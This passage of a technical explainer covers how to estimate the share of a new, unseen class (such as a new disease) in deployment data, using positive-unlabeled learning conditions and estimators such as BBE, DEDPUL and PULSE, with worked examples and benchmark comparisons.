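For two known classes, A and B, linear independence means that neither distribution is a constant multiple of the other on W. Suppose instead that every input that never occurs in the new class is twice as common in A as in B. Raising A's share by 0.01 and lowering B's by 0.02 would leave the target distribution unchanged on those inputs. The new class occurs at all other inputs, so a slightly different distribution for it could offset the change there. The altered shares, including a new-class share 0.01 higher, would then fit the data equally well. This argument requires every class, including the new one, to have a positive share of the target data.

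Weak positivity does not guarantee a unique answer, as Garg and colleagues show with an example of two known classes and five possible inputs. The last two columns of the table show how the new class would have to be distributed over the inputs for each of two possible values of the new share.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Target data | New class, share 0.40 | New class, share 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
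| x1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.356 | 0.1700 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.207 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.0065 |
| x4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.0097 |
| x5 | 0 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.7625 | 0.9839 |

(The paper prints 0.0645 for x3 in the last column. This appears to be a misprint, because the column would then add up to more than one.)

Suppose W consists of x3 and x4. If all target cases with these inputs belong to known classes, the shares of classes 1 and 2 must satisfy 0.20 q(1) + 0.10 q(2) = 0.090 and 0.10 q(1) + 0.04 q(2) = 0.042. Each share is then 0.30, which leaves 0.40 for the new class. Taking x1 and x2 as W instead gives 0.19 for class 1, 0.50 for class 2 and 0.31 for the new class. Both solutions reproduce the target column exactly and satisfy weak positivity, although the ratio of class 2 to class 1 is 1 in the first and more than 2 in the second.

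Choosing the smallest new share would not single out one solution. Input x2 occurs in 30% of each known class and 20.7% of the target data, so the total known share is at most 0.69 and the smallest new share is 0.31. But the equations for x2 and x3 give another solution with that new share, in which classes 1 and 2 have shares of 0.21 and 0.48 instead of 0.19 and 0.50. Every split between these two also fits. Requiring irreducibility would not single out one solution either, because both columns satisfy it. In each, the new class is absent from inputs where both known classes occur, so it contains no portion of any mixture of them.

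Strong positivity removes the ambiguity by requiring, for every known class, an input that occurs in that class and in no other, known or new. (On the set of these inputs, the matrix of the values p(x|j) is diagonal.) In the running example, suppose a certain finding occurs only in class A, and that 10% of A cases and 5% of all target cases have it. The share of A must then be 0.50. If another finding occurs only in class B, and 20% of B cases and 6% of all target cases have it, the share of B is 0.30, and the new class has the remaining 0.20. As with a single known class, the monitor can find each share as the lowest value of q(x)/p(x|j), without knowing which inputs are exclusive to a class.

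If a class has no exclusive input, this lowest ratio can be higher than the class's true share. In the table of five inputs, the lowest ratio is 0.42 for class 1 and 0.636 for class 2. These add up to more than one, so using them as the class shares would make the new share negative.

Separability requires that the new class never produce an input that occurs in the source data. The known classes may overlap heavily, as long as their distributions are linearly independent over the source inputs. Under these conditions, every target case in the region covered by the source data belongs to a known class, and the fraction of target cases outside that region is the new class's share. Inside the region, the monitor has an ordinary label-shift problem and can solve linear equations for the known classes' shares.

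Strong positivity allows the new class to overlap the known ones, as long as each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, while separability rules out any overlap between the new class and the known ones. The answer can be unique even when neither condition holds. Garg and colleagues give a second example, with two known classes and four inputs, in which every input occurs in both known classes and two also occur in the new class. Only one of the six ways to pick two inputs as W gives a solution without negative shares or probabilities, and the new share in that solution is 0.40. The same search works for any finite set of inputs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For continuous inputs, Garg and colleagues use a stricter form of linear independence, which a change on a set of probability zero cannot create.

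### Why the data cannot confirm these conditions

All of these conditions concern the new class's distribution, and the monitor has no sample known to come from it. If the target data fit an irreducible new class with a share of 0.20, they also fit a new class with a share of 0.60 that is not irreducible, formed by redefining half of the known cases as new. The source and target data are the same in both situations, so a test that uses only these data must give the same result in both. The same argument applies to the other conditions, because the redefined new class occurs wherever the known classes do.

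The data can sometimes refute a condition. The source data alone show that strong positivity fails in the table, since every input that occurs in class 1 also occurs in class 2. Separability fails there too. It would make the new share 0.305, the fraction of target cases at x5, but the target frequency of x2 requires a new share of at least 0.31. A condition that survives such checks may still be false, so the case for it has to come from what doctors know about the diseases. Each can fail in plausible ways:

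- Irreducibility fails if some patients with the new disease present just as patients with a known disease do, across the whole range from mild to severe. With one known disease, a new share of 0.20 and 30% of new patients like this, the smallest new share would be at most 0.14.
- The anchor-set condition fails if the input is a noisy measurement for which any reading is possible in either disease.
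- Weak positivity fails if A and B differ only in severe cases, and the new disease never looks mild but can produce any severe scan. The mild scans are then free of new cases but cannot separate A from B.
- Strong positivity fails if doctors have mislabelled a few randomly chosen A patients as B, because every presentation of A then also occurs in class B.
- Separability fails if healthy patients are one of the known classes and a few patients with the new disease have normal scans.

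The new share can sometimes be estimated even when the new class overlaps with a known one. For example, a new disease that produces only symptoms also seen in a known disease can still be irreducible, provided the known disease has some presentation that the new one lacks. Irreducibility fails when every presentation of the known disease is also reasonably common in the new one.

Liu and colleagues object that conditions like separability are hard to enforce in practice and that normal distributions violate them. They obtain a unique answer by assuming a formula for the ratios between class densities. Ivanov makes no such assumption and estimates the largest share the known classes could have together, accepting that their true share may be lower. Subtracting this from one gives the smallest possible new share, assuming only that the known classes look the same in deployment as in training.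 This minimum can understate how many patients have the new disease, but with enough data it will not overstate it.

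## Estimating the new share when there is one known class

With one known class, estimation starts from the formula in the previous section. The largest known share that fits the data is the lowest value of q(x)/p(x), where q is the target density and p is the known-class density. Subtracting this value from one gives the true new share if the new class is irreducible, and an underestimate otherwise. Papers on PU learning usually report the known share, so an overestimate in those papers corresponds to an underestimate of the new share.

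Suppose that every scan shows one of three patterns and that 20% of target cases are new.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New cases | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Target data | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Target divided by known | 0.80 | 1.13 | none |

The lowest ratio is 0.80, so the new share is 0.20. The new class never shows pattern 1, which makes it irreducible even though it overlaps with the known class on pattern 2.

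### Why the ratio is hard to estimate directly

A monitor has samples instead of exact distributions, and real inputs have far more than three patterns. Fifty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than 10¹⁵ ways, so a hospital with 10,000 records would see most combinations once or never. If a combination occurs in one known case and no target case, its ratio is zero, and the formula would then give a new share of 100%.

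The minimum is also unreliable with few inputs, because the lowest ratio is likely to be one that sampling error has pushed down. Suppose there is no new class and the monitor sorts 10,000 source and 10,000 target cases into 100 equally common bins. Each bin holds about 100 cases from each sample, give or take 10. The lowest of the 100 ratios would typically be about 0.70, and the formula would give a new share of 0.30.

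A domain discriminator trained on equally many source and target cases reduces each input to one number, s(x), its probability that the case comes from the source data (one minus the output described in the first section). An ideal discriminator gives s = p/(p + q), so q/p equals (1 − s)/s. In the example, the scores are 0.556 for pattern 1, 0.469 for pattern 2 and 0 for pattern 3. Ivanov proves that the ratio between the two distributions of scores has the same minimum as the ratio between the two distributions of inputs, because all inputs with the same score have the same ratio. The monitor can therefore compare two samples of scores, however many features the inputs have. It should score cases that the discriminator did not see in training, since a large network can memorise which sample each training case came from.

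### Reading the share from the scores

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, estimate the share with a classifier trained to tell labelled cases from the rest. They consider a single sample in which every positive case has the same chance c of being labelled, an assumption they call "selected completely at random". The classifier's score then estimates c times the probability that a case is positive. An input that occurs only in positive cases has a score of exactly c, so the average score of held-out labelled cases estimates c. Dividing the labelled fraction of the sample by c gives the share of positives.

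A monitor can imitate this by pooling the two samples and treating source cases as the labelled ones. If the pool has 10,000 source cases and 10,000 target cases, and 8,000 of the target cases are known, then 10,000 of the 18,000 known cases come from the source. So c is 10/18, or 0.556, and the known share of the target is 1/c − 1 = 0.80.

Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the positive share cannot be recovered when the labelled and unlabelled samples are drawn separately, as a monitor's are. The calculation above gets round this by assuming that every labelled case has an input that only positives have. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that the method works only if the two classes do not overlap at all. In Pattern 2 they do overlap. The average score of known cases is 0.70 × 0.556 + 0.30 × 0.469 = 0.530, which gives a known share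 of 0.889 and a new share of 0.111. Overlap always makes the estimated new share too low, because new cases that resemble known ones lower the known cases' scores.

Elkan and Noto also propose taking the highest score as c. In the example, that is pattern 1's score of 0.556, which gives a new share of 0.20 despite the overlap. But the result then depends on a single case, and if that case's score is too high by chance, the estimate will be too high as well. Elkan and Noto prefer the average score because it varies less from sample to sample, while Ivanov used the highest score in a 2019 comparison of methods because it gave better results.

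Both versions treat the scores as probabilities, so the discriminator must be calibrated. Training often includes regularisation, a penalty on complex models, which pulls scores towards 0.5. If it moved pattern 1's score halfway to 0.5, to 0.528, the maximum would give a new share of 0.105. The order of the scores and the ratio between their two distributions would not change.

The method did well in Elkan and Noto's original test, which used 2,453 records from a specialised protein database and 4,906 from a general one. They already knew that 348 of the general records belonged to the specialised kind. Their estimates of c were within 0.15% of the true 0.876, which gives a known share between 0.070 and 0.072, compared with the true 0.071. The data suited the method because a simple linear classifier separated the two kinds of record with an AUC of 0.99, leaving little overlap to cause bias.

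### Subtracting the known class

Another approach is to guess the known class's share k, subtract k p(x) from q(x), and check whether the remainder could be a valid distribution after rescaling. It could be only if k is no more than the largest share the known class could have.

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, make this check without estimating either density. A kernel, or similarity function, implicitly describes each case by a long list of features. The method averages these features over each sample and subtracts the known average from the target average in the proportion that k implies. It then measures the distance from the result to the nearest weighted average of the actual cases' features. This distance stays near zero until k passes the largest known share, then grows. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning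 with Augmented Classes* (2019), which uses the method, explains that either the distance or its gradient can indicate the turning point. With finite samples the curve bends gradually, so the estimate depends partly on the threshold for calling the distance nonzero.

The kernel method assumes irreducibility, and Garg and colleagues credit it as the first practical algorithm proved to converge to the true share. Where the assumption fails, the method converges to a new share that is too small. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2016 experiments, KM2, the better of the method's two versions on the waveform dataset, had an average error there of 0.032 with 400 cases in total and 0.012 with 3,200. The error of Elkan and Noto's method fell only from 0.127 to 0.102, so most of it was bias that extra data could not remove. On the mushroom dataset with 3,200 cases, however, KM2's error was 0.067 and Elkan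 and Noto's was 0.035.

KM2 has practical limits for monitoring. Ivanov had to compress images to 50 features before running it, and to cut its input to 4,000 cases because it could not handle large datasets. It also performed poorly when 95% of the target cases belonged to the known class, which is roughly the situation when a new disease first arrives.

Other methods choose the k that minimises a divergence between k p(x) and q(x). *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes why this can make the known share too large and how du Plessis and colleagues corrected it. Minimising an ordinary divergence can give a k that is too large for some inputs because it improves the fit on others. In the three-pattern example, minimising the Pearson divergence, a squared measure of misfit, gives k = 0.877 and a new share of 0.123. Du Plessis and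 colleagues rule out any k for which k p(x) exceeds q(x) anywhere. With exact distributions, the best remaining k is 0.80.

### Comparing the two distributions of scores

Ivanov's method, DEDPUL, relies on the ratio between the score distributions instead of the scores' values:

1. Train the discriminator and score all cases by cross-validation, so that no case receives a score from a model trained on it.
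2. Smooth the scores of the source cases into a density curve, do the same for the target cases, and divide the first curve by the second to get a ratio R for each target case. Smooth R as well, forcing it to rise with the score in the upper part of the range.
3. Start with a known share of 1. Multiply it by R to get each target case's probability of being known, and cut any value above 1 down to 1.
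4. Average these probabilities over the target cases to get the next known share. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the share stops changing.

In the example, R is 1.25 for pattern 1, 0.882 for pattern 2 and 0 for pattern 3. Starting from a known share of 1, the method caps pattern 1's probability at 1, and the average is 0.56 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.882 = 0.86. The next rounds give 0.818 and 0.805, and the values approach 0.80. If the known share is 0.80 or less, no probability needs capping and the average equals that share. The method could therefore stop at any known share up to 0.80, and starting from 1 finds the largest.

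Averaging over the whole target sample makes the estimate much less sensitive to noise than using the single lowest ratio. When Ivanov replaced the averaging with a low quantile of the ratio, the errors were much larger, especially when most target cases belonged to the known class.

The iteration sometimes fails. Errors in the density curves can make the average lower than the input at every value, and the known share then falls to zero, as if every target case were new. When this happens, DEDPUL switches to the point where the gap between the input and the average bends most sharply. Ivanov could not explain the failure and recommends plotting the gap. Garg and colleagues say the failure happens often, but Ivanov describes it as the less frequent outcome. A monitor should treat a new share of 1 as a failed run until other evidence supports it.

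DEDPUL aims at the largest known share, so it too underestimates the new share when irreducibility fails. Density errors can push it either way.

### Best Bin Estimation

Best Bin Estimation (BBE), from Garg and colleagues, avoids density curves by counting the cases above a threshold. Let K(c) be the fraction of held-out known cases that score at least c, and T(c) the same fraction for target cases. If no new case scores that high, the target cases above c are all known, and T(c)/K(c) is exactly the known share. If some do, the ratio is larger:

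T(c)/K(c) = known share + new share × N(c)/K(c)

where N(c) is the fraction of new cases above c. A high threshold usually makes N(c) small, but it also leaves few cases to count. BBE balances the two by choosing the c that minimises

T(c)/K(c) + (1 + γ)/K(c) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n_T)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_K))]

Here n_T and n_K are the numbers of target and known cases, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a margin for sampling error, which grows as K(c) shrinks. The constant δ is the accepted probability that the margin is too small, and γ is a small positive number that stops the rule from choosing a nearly empty bin. BBE returns T(c)/K(c) at the chosen threshold, without the margin. (One line of the published algorithm swaps the definitions of the two fractions, and a literal implementation of it would invert the ratio.)

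In this example, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and the true new share is 0.20. The last two columns of the table show the quantity to minimise when each sample has 1,000 cases and when each has 100,000.

| Threshold | Known above | Target above | Ratio | With margin, 1,000 cases | With margin, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.087 | 1.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.874 | **0.965** | 0.883 |
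| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.412 | 0.824 | 0.998 | **0.841** |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.800 | 1.884 | 0.908 |

With 1,000 cases in each sample, the bracket in the formula is 2 × √(3.689/2,000) = 0.0859, and multiplying by 1.01 gives 0.0868. Dividing by K(c) gives a margin of 0.091 at threshold 0.5 and 1.084 at 0.99. The rule picks 0.5 and returns a known share of 0.874, so the estimated new share is 0.126. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the margins are a tenth as large, the rule picks 0.9, and the estimated new share is 0.176.

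No new case scores above 0.99, so that threshold would give the correct 0.20. But with 1,000 cases in each sample, only about 80 known and 64 target cases lie above it, and their ratio has a standard error of about 0.13. BBE would need roughly 1.4 million cases in each sample before it chose 0.99 over 0.9. (An ideal discriminator trained on equal samples would never give a score above 0.556 here. These scores are uncalibrated, which does no harm, because BBE uses only their order.)

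A monitor who reran BBE as more data arrived would see the estimated new share rise from 0.126 to 0.176 even if the patient population had not changed. To compare estimates over time, the monitor should keep the sample sizes equal or fix the threshold in advance.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the minimised quantity is no smaller than the known share, so one minus that quantity is a lower limit on the new share. At 90% confidence, this limit is 0.035 with 1,000 cases and 0.159 with 100,000.

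Garg and colleagues prove that BBE's error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size if a fixed fraction of the known class, and none of the new class, scores above some threshold. They call this a pure positive bin. The discriminator need not rank all cases correctly. In their two-feature example, training produces a tilted boundary that departs from the ideal ranking, but the top-scoring cases still all belong to the known class. If the best bin is not pure, BBE underestimates the new share even with unlimited data. The size of the underestimate is the new share times the lowest value of N(c)/K(c).

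*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses BBE to estimate how common a condition is, but states the rule as the minimum of T(c)/K(c), without the margin. That minimum tends to occur at a nearly empty bin where the ratio is low by chance, which makes the estimated new share too high. Garg and colleagues found that minimising the raw ratio gave poor estimates for this reason.

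A large network trained for too long starts to memorise the target sample. It then gives low scores to known cases in that sample, which makes the top bin less pure. Garg and colleagues' full algorithm, (TED)ⁿ, counters this by alternating between BBE and retraining. After each estimate of the known share, it drops that proportion of the target training data, choosing the cases that look most like the known class, and trains for another round on the rest. It begins with ordinary discriminator training because early estimates of the known share are often close to 1, and using them would remove nearly all the target data.

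### How the estimators compare

Garg and colleagues compared the methods in 2021 on images and text, with half of the target cases known. The datasets were CIFAR-10 photographs (the first five classes against the rest, and dogs against cats), MNIST handwritten digits (0–4 against 5–9, and 1 against 7) and IMDb film reviews (positive against negative). AlphaMax, from Jain and colleagues, searches for the share at which the likelihood of the data begins to change. TIcE, from Bekker and Davis, uses decision trees to search for a region of mostly known cases. The table gives the average absolute error in the share. KM2 and TIcE do not use the network, so their errors on a given dataset are the same for every network.

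| Data and network | (TED)ⁿ | BBE | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR halves, ResNet | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| CIFAR halves, all-convolutional | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| CIFAR halves, simple network | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.138 | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
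| Dogs and cats, all-convolutional | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
| MNIST halves, simple network | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Digits 1 and 7, simple network | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| IMDb reviews, BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.120 | none | none |

(TED)ⁿ has the lowest error in six of the eight rows. BBE alone is about level with DEDPUL, doing better in two rows, tying in one and doing slightly worse in five. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that BBE dominates earlier methods. The gaps are also smaller than the variation between runs. In a separate experiment by Garg and colleagues, BBE's error was 0.120 for dogs and cats with ResNet and 0.008 for the digits 1 and 7, compared with 0.176 and 0.023 here.

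The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of estimator. On the CIFAR halves, replacing the simple network with a ResNet reduced the error of (TED)ⁿ from 0.225 to 0.026. With the simple network, (TED)ⁿ did worse than even KM2, which does not use a network.

For every estimator in the table that uses a discriminator, except (TED)ⁿ, Garg and colleagues stopped training when the discriminator was most accurate on labelled examples of both classes. A monitor has no labelled new cases and could not do this, so the errors for BBE and DEDPUL are optimistic. All the figures are for a new share of 0.50, and an error of 0.03 matters far more if the new share is 0.05. Ivanov's 2019 experiments varied the known share from 0.05 to 0.95 on ten datasets. DEDPUL had significantly lower errors overall than KM2, TIcE and Elkan and Noto's method, but the comparison did not include BBE, which did not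 yet exist.

Recent work has not settled how the leading methods rank. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, return to kernels and report that their estimator performs as well as its competitors or better. They also give an error bound that can be calculated in practice. But their method needs labelled positives and a sample of the whole source population, including negatives, to estimate how the share has changed in a later sample. It would therefore be better suited to tracking a new class that is already established than to detecting its first appearance.

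*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) estimates the share by assuming a flexible form for the ratio between the two class densities. It proves that, in large samples, the estimate is normally distributed around the true share, which is the usual basis for a confidence interval. This guarantee depends on the assumed form being correct.

Researchers still use different estimators. The chest X-ray paper used BBE in August 2026, while *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (October 2026) refers readers to the methods of Scott, Ramaswamy and Yao. For monitoring images or text, (TED)ⁿ has the best published results among the methods in the 2021 table, and DEDPUL is a reasonable check on it because it handles the scores differently. If the two estimates differ by much, the discriminator is a likely cause. Agreement is weaker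 evidence that the estimates are right, because both methods underestimate the new share when irreducibility fails.

### When the new class contains cases that look known

Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, try to reduce this remaining bias by a step they call regrouping. Choose a small set A of inputs that look most like the known class, and count any new cases in A as known. What is left of the new class never occurs in A, so A is an anchor set and the usual estimators apply. The price is a slightly different target:

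regrouped known share = true known share + new share × fraction of new cases in A

In an example from the previous section, 70% of known cases and 10% of new cases showed a certain pattern. The true new share was 0.20, but the smallest new share that fitted the data was 0.171. Suppose A contains half of the cases with the pattern, chosen by an irrelevant feature. A then includes 5% of the new cases, so the regrouped known share is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81. The estimated new share would be 0.19, which is closer to the truth than 0.171.

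This calculation requires moving only the new cases in A, but nobody knows which cases those are, so Yao and colleagues approximate it. They train a discriminator and copy the target cases that look most like the known class, up to 10% of the target sample, into the known sample. They then run an existing estimator on the enlarged sample.

On nine tabular datasets, with samples of 800 to 3,200 cases, this reduced the average error of all five estimators tested. KM2's error fell from 0.117 to 0.111, AlphaMax's from 0.116 to 0.100, and Elkan and Noto's from 0.311 to 0.297. On the shuttle dataset with 3,200 cases, however, KM2's error rose from 0.018 to 0.030. Neither DEDPUL nor BBE was tested.

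Copying can overcorrect badly with an estimator that is good at finding small regions. Suppose each sample has 10,000 cases, and A holds 1,200 of the known cases and 1,000 of the target cases, a ratio of 0.83. After copying, A holds 2,200 of 11,000 known cases, or 20%, but still 10% of the target cases, so the ratio falls to 0.50. An estimator that isolated A would then report a new share of at least 0.50. KM2 seems to smooth over such regions. In a simulation where irreducibility held, its estimates barely moved until the copied fraction reached about 17.5%. BBE searches for such regions, so the reported gains may not carry over to it.

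Regrouping is also subject to the limit described in the previous section, because it gives the same answer for every new share that fits the data. Its success on benchmarks suggests that moderate overlap is common in them, but it does not make the share identifiable without assumptions.

An assumption other than irreducibility can give the correct new share. Suppose doctors record two findings that are independent within each class, so among patients of the same class, having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Each finding occurs in 50% of known cases and 70% of new cases, and the new share is 0.20. The ratio of target frequency to known frequency is lowest for patients with neither finding, who make up 25% of known cases and 21.8% of target cases. Assuming irreducibility would therefore give a new share of only 0.128. But if the monitor subtracts the corresponding known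 share of 0.872, the two findings are correlated in the remainder. They are independent there only if the monitor subtracts a known share of 0.80, so assuming independence gives the correct new share of 0.20.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) combines share estimation with a test for this kind of independence. It uses two unlabelled samples that mix the same two classes in different proportions. A monitor's source data would be an extreme case of such a sample, containing only the known class. Independence is a strong assumption for medical data. If severe cases of a disease tend to show both findings and mild cases neither, the findings are correlated within the class. A monitor can check for this correlation among the known cases but has no labelled new cases on which to repeat the check.

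## Estimating all shares when several known classes have shifted

The methods in the previous section compare the target data with a single known distribution. When there are several known classes, the pooled source sample can serve as that distribution only if those classes keep the same proportions relative to one another in the target data.

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of A and B cases, and the two classes' inputs don't overlap. In deployment, 90% of cases are A, 10% are B, and there is no new class. Inputs typical of A are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data, and inputs typical of B are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as common. The lowest ratio is 0.2, so a pooled estimate of the known share is 0.2, which implies that 80% of target cases are new. Split equally between A and B, as in training, the estimated known share covers all the B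 cases but only a ninth of the A cases, and the method counts the remaining A cases as new.

In the running example, the ratios are 0.50/0.50 = 1 for A and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for B, so pooling gives a new share of 0.40, twice the true value. If B disappeared from the target data, the estimated new share would be 1. The error is smaller when A and B overlap, because fewer inputs then clearly belong to B. The estimate can't serve as a lower limit either, because pooling makes it too high, even though overlap between the new class and a known one makes it too low.

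In their 2022 experiments, Garg and colleagues tested a pooled method that combined a domain discriminator with Elkan and Noto's estimator. On CIFAR-10 photographs, where 21.5% of target cases belonged to the new class, its estimate of that share was off by an average of 33.1 percentage points. An underestimate could be off by at most 21.5 points, so the method must have overestimated the share in at least some runs.

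### One problem per known class

Sanderson and Scott avoid pooling by estimating each known class's share separately. For class A, they treat A as the only labelled class and group everything else in the target data together. In the running example, this gives

q(x) = 0.50 p(x|A) + 0.50 × [0.6 p(x|B) + 0.4 q(x|new)]

This is a PU problem with A as the positive class. A change in B's share alters the contents of the brackets, but the method requires no assumptions about them. The monitor solves a second PU problem for B and subtracts both shares from 1, leaving 1 − 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for the new class.

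Each problem needs its own irreducibility condition. No mixture of the other classes, known or new, may contain a portion of A's distribution, and the same must hold for B. This is satisfied if each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, which is close to the strong positivity condition described earlier. Sanderson and Scott consider this reasonable for handwritten digits, since nobody could mistake a very clearly written digit for another. They prove that under these conditions every estimated share, including the new class's, converges to its true value.

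Sanderson and Scott's practical estimator uses a classifier trained to tell source A cases from target cases. It flags cases in order, starting with those least like A, and plots the fraction of target cases flagged against the fraction of A cases flagged. Near the end of this curve, only the cases most like A remain unflagged. The slope there is the lowest ratio of target density to A density, which is A's share. Few cases determine the end of the curve, so they fit a smooth curve to all the points and use the slope at its end.

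They tested the method on 18 tabular datasets, withholding one class from each and varying its share from 1% to 99%. The error of closed-set methods rose linearly with the new class's share, while their method adapted to the new class. When every class was known, their method had a higher average total error than the EM algorithm on the five datasets with more than two classes (0.143 compared with 0.098). EM can use the fact that the known shares add up to one.

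The same approach can give a range. Subtracting the upper limits on all the known shares from one gives a lower limit on the new share. In Sanderson and Scott's tests, 95% intervals built from such limits contained the true class share 97% of the time on the datasets with more than two classes, but only 82% of the time on a thyroid dataset with 33 test cases.

### How the errors add up

None of those datasets had more than seven classes. With many known classes, subtracting their estimated shares from one becomes a poor way to find the new class's share, because the errors in the separate estimates accumulate.

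Suppose the estimates in the running example are 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B, when the true shares are 0.50 and 0.30. These small errors together leave only 0.10 for the new class, whose true share is 0.20. Such errors rarely cancel, because PU estimators tend to overestimate the labelled class's share, and each overestimate lowers the estimate of the new class's share.

The problem is worst for rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the target data, and half of its members score above BBE's threshold along with 1% of all other cases, BBE's estimate is (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01)/0.5, or about 0.030, three times the true share. With 30 such classes, the estimates would add up to 0.89 instead of 0.30, leaving about 0.11 for a new class that made up 70% of the data.

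Garg and colleagues tried this reduction with BBE on seven datasets. On four of them, the error in the new share was as large as the share itself, and estimating the new share as zero would give the same error. The most extreme case was CIFAR-100, where the 85 known classes made up 70% of the target data and the absolute errors in their estimated shares added up to 6.31. Underestimates can account for at most 0.70 of that, so the estimated known shares must have added up to at least 5.6, although a valid total cannot exceed one.

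### PULSE

The method that Garg and colleagues propose instead is called PULSE, for "positive and unlabeled learning post label shift estimation". It still estimates each known class separately, but uses the results only to find how common the known classes are relative to one another. It then solves one PU problem to find the new share:

1. Split the source and target data into training and held-out parts, and train an ordinary classifier on the source part, with one label per known class.
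2. For each known class, apply BBE to the classifier's probability for that class, using the class's held-out source cases and all held-out target cases.
3. Divide the estimates by their total to get the relative shares of the known classes.
4. Resample the source data to match those relative shares.
5. Treat the resampled source data as one known class, and estimate the new share by alternating between BBE and retraining a discriminator, as in (TED)ⁿ.
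6. Multiply the relative shares by the known share that remains.

In the example, step 2 gives 0.54 and 0.36, which add up to 0.90. Dividing by 0.90 gives relative shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the monitor resamples the source data from 50:50 to 60:40. If step 5 then gives a new share of 0.18, the known share is 0.82, and the shares of A and B are 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492 and 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.328.

| | A | B | New |
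|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One problem per class | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| PULSE | 0.492 | 0.328 | 0.18 |

Step 3 removes any overestimate that is the same percentage for every known class. If both estimates had been 12.5% too high, at 0.5625 and 0.3375, the relative shares would have been exactly right, at 0.625 and 0.375. Here B's estimate is 20% too high and A's only 8%, so some error remains.

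That error carries over into step 5 as a mild form of the pooling error. If A, B and the new class did not overlap, the ratios after resampling would be 0.50/0.60 = 0.833 for A and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for B. With unlimited data, an estimator that found the lowest ratio would give a new share of 0.25 instead of 0.20. Overlap between the new class and the known ones lowers the estimate, so the two errors may partly cancel, as they would have to for step 5 to give 0.18.

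A new class that resembles only one known class causes more trouble. Suppose the source classifier confidently assigns many new cases to B, so that step 2 gives 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. The relative shares are then 0.526 and 0.474. If the discriminator in step 5 can isolate true B cases, the ratio for B is 0.30/0.474 = 0.633, and PULSE estimates the new class's share at about 0.37. Simply subtracting the step 2 estimates from 1 would give 0.05. A monitor can compute both numbers from the same run, and a gap this wide suggests that the relative shares may be wrong.

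Garg and colleagues describe the rescaling as a heuristic and hope to replace it with a direct estimate of all the shares together. In 2025, Liu and colleagues estimated the shares this way with a likelihood method. Garg and colleagues also tried methods designed for separability, where the new class never overlaps with the known ones, but found them less stable than PULSE.

### What the error bound requires

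For the estimates from step 2, before any rescaling, Garg and colleagues prove a limit on the total error. It has a sampling term and an impurity term. With k known classes, n source cases and m target cases, the sampling term is roughly proportional to

√(k³ log k / n) + √(k² log k / m)

Quadrupling both samples halves this term. If the number of known classes doubles, keeping the term the same takes about eight times as many source cases and four times as many target cases, ignoring the logarithm. The source sample has to grow faster because it is split among the classes. The bound's constant is unspecified, so a monitor can't use the bound to calculate a margin of error.

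More data does not reduce the impurity term. For each known class, this term compares the fraction of all other target cases above the best threshold with the fraction of the class's own members above it. It is zero if every known class has a pure positive bin, a condition BBE also requires with only one known class. Garg and colleagues checked this condition on CIFAR-10 and found that it approximately held for small top bins, but purity fell as the bins grew.

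This check used the true labels of the target data. Without those labels, a monitor can use held-out source data to see whether examples from other known classes fall in a class's top bin, but not whether examples from the new class do.

The error in the final new share also depends on the relative shares. According to a further result by Garg and colleagues, one part of this error is the known share multiplied by the relative error in the fraction of source data above the discriminator's threshold. In the example without overlap, the top bin contains only B cases. B should make up 0.375 of the resampled source data but makes up 0.40, so this part of the error is 0.80 × 0.025/0.40 = 0.05, which is the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.25.

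### The 2022 experiments

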